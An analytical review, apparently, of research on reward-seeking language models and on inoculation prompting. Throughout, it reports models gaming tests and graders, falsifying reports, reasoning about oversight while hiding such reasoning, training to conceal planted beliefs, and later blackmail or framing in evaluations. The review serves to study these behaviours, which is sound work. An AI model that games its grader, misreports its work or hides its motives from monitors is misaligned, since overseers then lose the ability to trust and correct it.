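Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeker as any model whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes *terminal* reward-seekers, which want approval for its own sake, and *instrumental* ones, such as schemers. Both kinds would follow the grader in every experiment so far, so these experiments don't distinguish a desire for approval from a long-term aim.

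In the discussion under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argued that a schemer wouldn't follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misalignment, and that the late checkpoint therefore looks like a model that simply wants reward in the current episode. The reply was that this model had never had safety training, so it had no particular reason to think that revealing itself would work against it. A schemer might also chase reward out of habit, because doing so had served it well, without thinking about its long-term aim each time. Offering the model something that only a schemer or only a reward-seeker would accept might not settle the question either, because this model reasoned at such length about the purpose of any test that almost any answer it gave would have had several explanations.

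The reply seems right that the behaviour fits both motives, but that doesn't make them equally likely. The person who wrote it also doubted that a model so limited at long tasks was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal.

Safety training may change these results, and the o3 checkpoints in the contrastive tests had none. Between the late checkpoint and the finished o3, the share of responses that falsified the report in the regulatory test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share that reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. But on an impossible coding task, the share with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model's motives in the regulatory test improved or only stopped appearing in its written reasoning. Running the contrastive test on the finished model would help answer this.

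Newer models show signs of similar tendencies. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The Fable 5 result is more informative because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

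A model may also seek reward only in some settings. For example, it might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, and most of their inputs were short programming tasks. They also point out that they compared the grader with only three other parties. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which they didn't include, might have had a stronger influence than any of them.

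### Fifty-two beliefs about reward models

An earlier experiment started from a model deliberately built to seek high scores from reward models. As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it makes no sense in the dish. Further training taught the model to conceal what it had learned. For testing, the researchers taught the model some of the beliefs without rewarding it for acting on them.

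The model did generalise. Højmark and colleagues say it behaved in line with its beliefs about what reward models prefer. *Diff Mining* gives independent evidence of one held-back belief, that reward models favour Spanish responses containing a colour word. The method compares the probabilities a model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. On Spanish text, colour words were among the tokens whose probability rose most.

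The colour words alone are weak evidence of a motive, because documents that discuss colour words and Spanish could make the model more likely to write such words in Spanish, whatever its motive. Acting on held-back beliefs is better evidence. If the model had only learned separate habits, each strengthened by its own reward, it would have no habit for a preference it had never been rewarded for satisfying. A single desire for a high score, however, would cover every preference the model knew about.

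But the experiment doesn't show how often this desire arises, since Marks and colleagues set out to create it. It also doesn't rule out the explanation that led Højmark and colleagues to abandon their first design: the model might have inferred that people like chocolate in recipes from the fact that reward models favor it. Training a second copy on the opposite claims, with users' preferences opposed to the reward model's, would test this.

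### The same cheating under a different instruction

The experiments so far change what a model believes after training, whereas *inoculation prompting* changes the instruction during training. Suppose a model earns reward by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. The prompt normally asks for a real solution, but developers can instead tell the model that passing the tests is all that matters, and reward the same program.

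In the reward table, this moves the reward for cheating from one row to another. If a motive depended only on which responses earn reward, the move would not change it.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made this comparison with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They took 103 programming problems and made some of the test cases wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Some training runs added an inoculation prompt, which described cheating as aligned behaviour in this case. By the end of training, the reward hackers cheated on nearly every problem, with or without the inoculation prompt.

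The researchers then tested the models on unrelated tasks. An automated auditor looked for deception and cooperation with misuse, and two scenarios gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or to frame a colleague. They combined the results into a single score, with higher scores meaning more misalignment. The five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

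Two groups of models learned to produce the same rewarded behaviour but generalised differently. This is strong evidence that a motive can't be inferred from the rewarded behaviour alone. But the result depends on the setup. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit. In their experiment, a prompt asking the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment, but the margins of error were too wide to conclude much.

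### Why the instruction matters

Two simpler experiments help explain the effect. Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses without a reward. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model then showed both traits on other topics. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, though still often in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the opposite effect.

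In the second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the instruction only to the Spanish examples made it answer reliably in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the response less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 95% of the time after one that asks for Spanish. To reach 99%, training has to raise the log-odds of Spanish by about 9.2 in the first case and only about 1.7 in the second. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the larger change is more likely to affect its answers to other prompts.

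The meaning of the instruction matters, not just its presence. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt saying the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented training on insecure code from causing broad misalignment. A prompt with similar wording that didn't mention errors had no such effect. In another test, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An inoculation prompt that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

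*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to inoculate better. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four cases, which fits the explanation based on surprise. But the effect could be sensitive to wording. In a test of whether a model agrees with a user's wrong answer, telling it in training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

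### Beliefs that don't inoculate

If an instruction has its effect because of its meaning, a belief with the same meaning might have the same effect. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to adopt this belief. It approved of cheating when asked, defended this view in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

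It then went through the same reinforcement learning, without an inoculation prompt, and became more misaligned than models that had read no documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than any run in the other group. Jose and Stastny also taught a model that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't have. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions this way more often. They conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character.

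This also matters for Højmark and colleagues, who use the same kind of training to change beliefs. A belief that a model states readily may not affect everything that a real belief would. The objection is weaker against their positive results, where the documents plainly changed what the models did. But it makes a small gap weaker evidence against reward seeking, since a model might seek reward but fail to use what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and found that models sometimes failed to apply a belief on complex tasks even though they could state it when asked.

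### What an inoculated model still does

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour tied to certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. When they asked the model its name in the format used in those answers, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They trained other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies almost never answered "Hitler" without the instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time when it was included.

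A request to be funny when roleplaying also brought the name back in some copies, as did the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If a model had learned a conditional desire to adopt an unexpected character when asked, it should not adopt one when told not to. Reacting to the familiar words regardless of their meaning is closer to a habit triggered by a cue.

Reinforcement learning differs from these experiments because the model learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for false answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. They trained it on those answers with the same prompt. On unrelated questions asked under that exact prompt, 11.6% of its responses were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Prompts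 with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning now had no effect. This looks more like a response to the prompt's meaning than to its wording. The misaligned responses still went beyond the request, because the prompt asked for false answers only to trivia.

Other results suggest that how the model interprets a prompt matters more than the wording alone. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that suppressed behaviour returned most strongly after prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal states predicted the behaviour better than similarity of text did, though this is a correlation in two sizes of one model family. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested models after reinforcement learning and found that adding a set of instructions to every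 test prompt made all of them more misaligned. The change was very small in models trained with an inoculation prompt and largest in models without inoculation, so a prompt can bring out bad behaviour even in models that were never inoculated.

### The prompt's part in forming a motive

In these experiments, the prompt specifies what the model should do, and during training it also affects which tendencies could have produced the rewarded response. If the prompt asks only for passing tests, an obedient model and a dishonest one would both cheat, so rewarding the cheating doesn't favour dishonesty. If the prompt asks for a real solution, obedience would discourage cheating, so the reward strengthens whatever made the model cheat anyway.

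This favours the view that a model has some general disposition, such as a standing desire to do what is asked or the character of a helpful assistant, that can explain its behaviour across many prompts. Separate habits for separate prompts wouldn't explain why cheating at programming leads to blackmail in one group of models but not the other. But certain cues revive suppressed behaviour, which suggests that models also have such habits.

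The results don't rule out a desire for approval, even in inoculated models. A model that wanted a high score would cheat under either instruction, and might then behave well in a test where it expected good behaviour to earn one. A low misalignment score can't distinguish it from an obedient model.

The contrastive test could distinguish a desire to do what is asked from reward-seeking. Researchers could take two models that cheat equally often, one trained with an inoculation prompt and one without, and give copies of each model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the user prefer. If inoculation preserves a desire to do what is asked, the inoculated model should follow the grader's preferences over the user's much less often than the other model does. If both models follow the grader's equally often, inoculation has prevented the wider misbehaviour without preventing reward-seeking.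 Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Jose and Stastny include this comparison.
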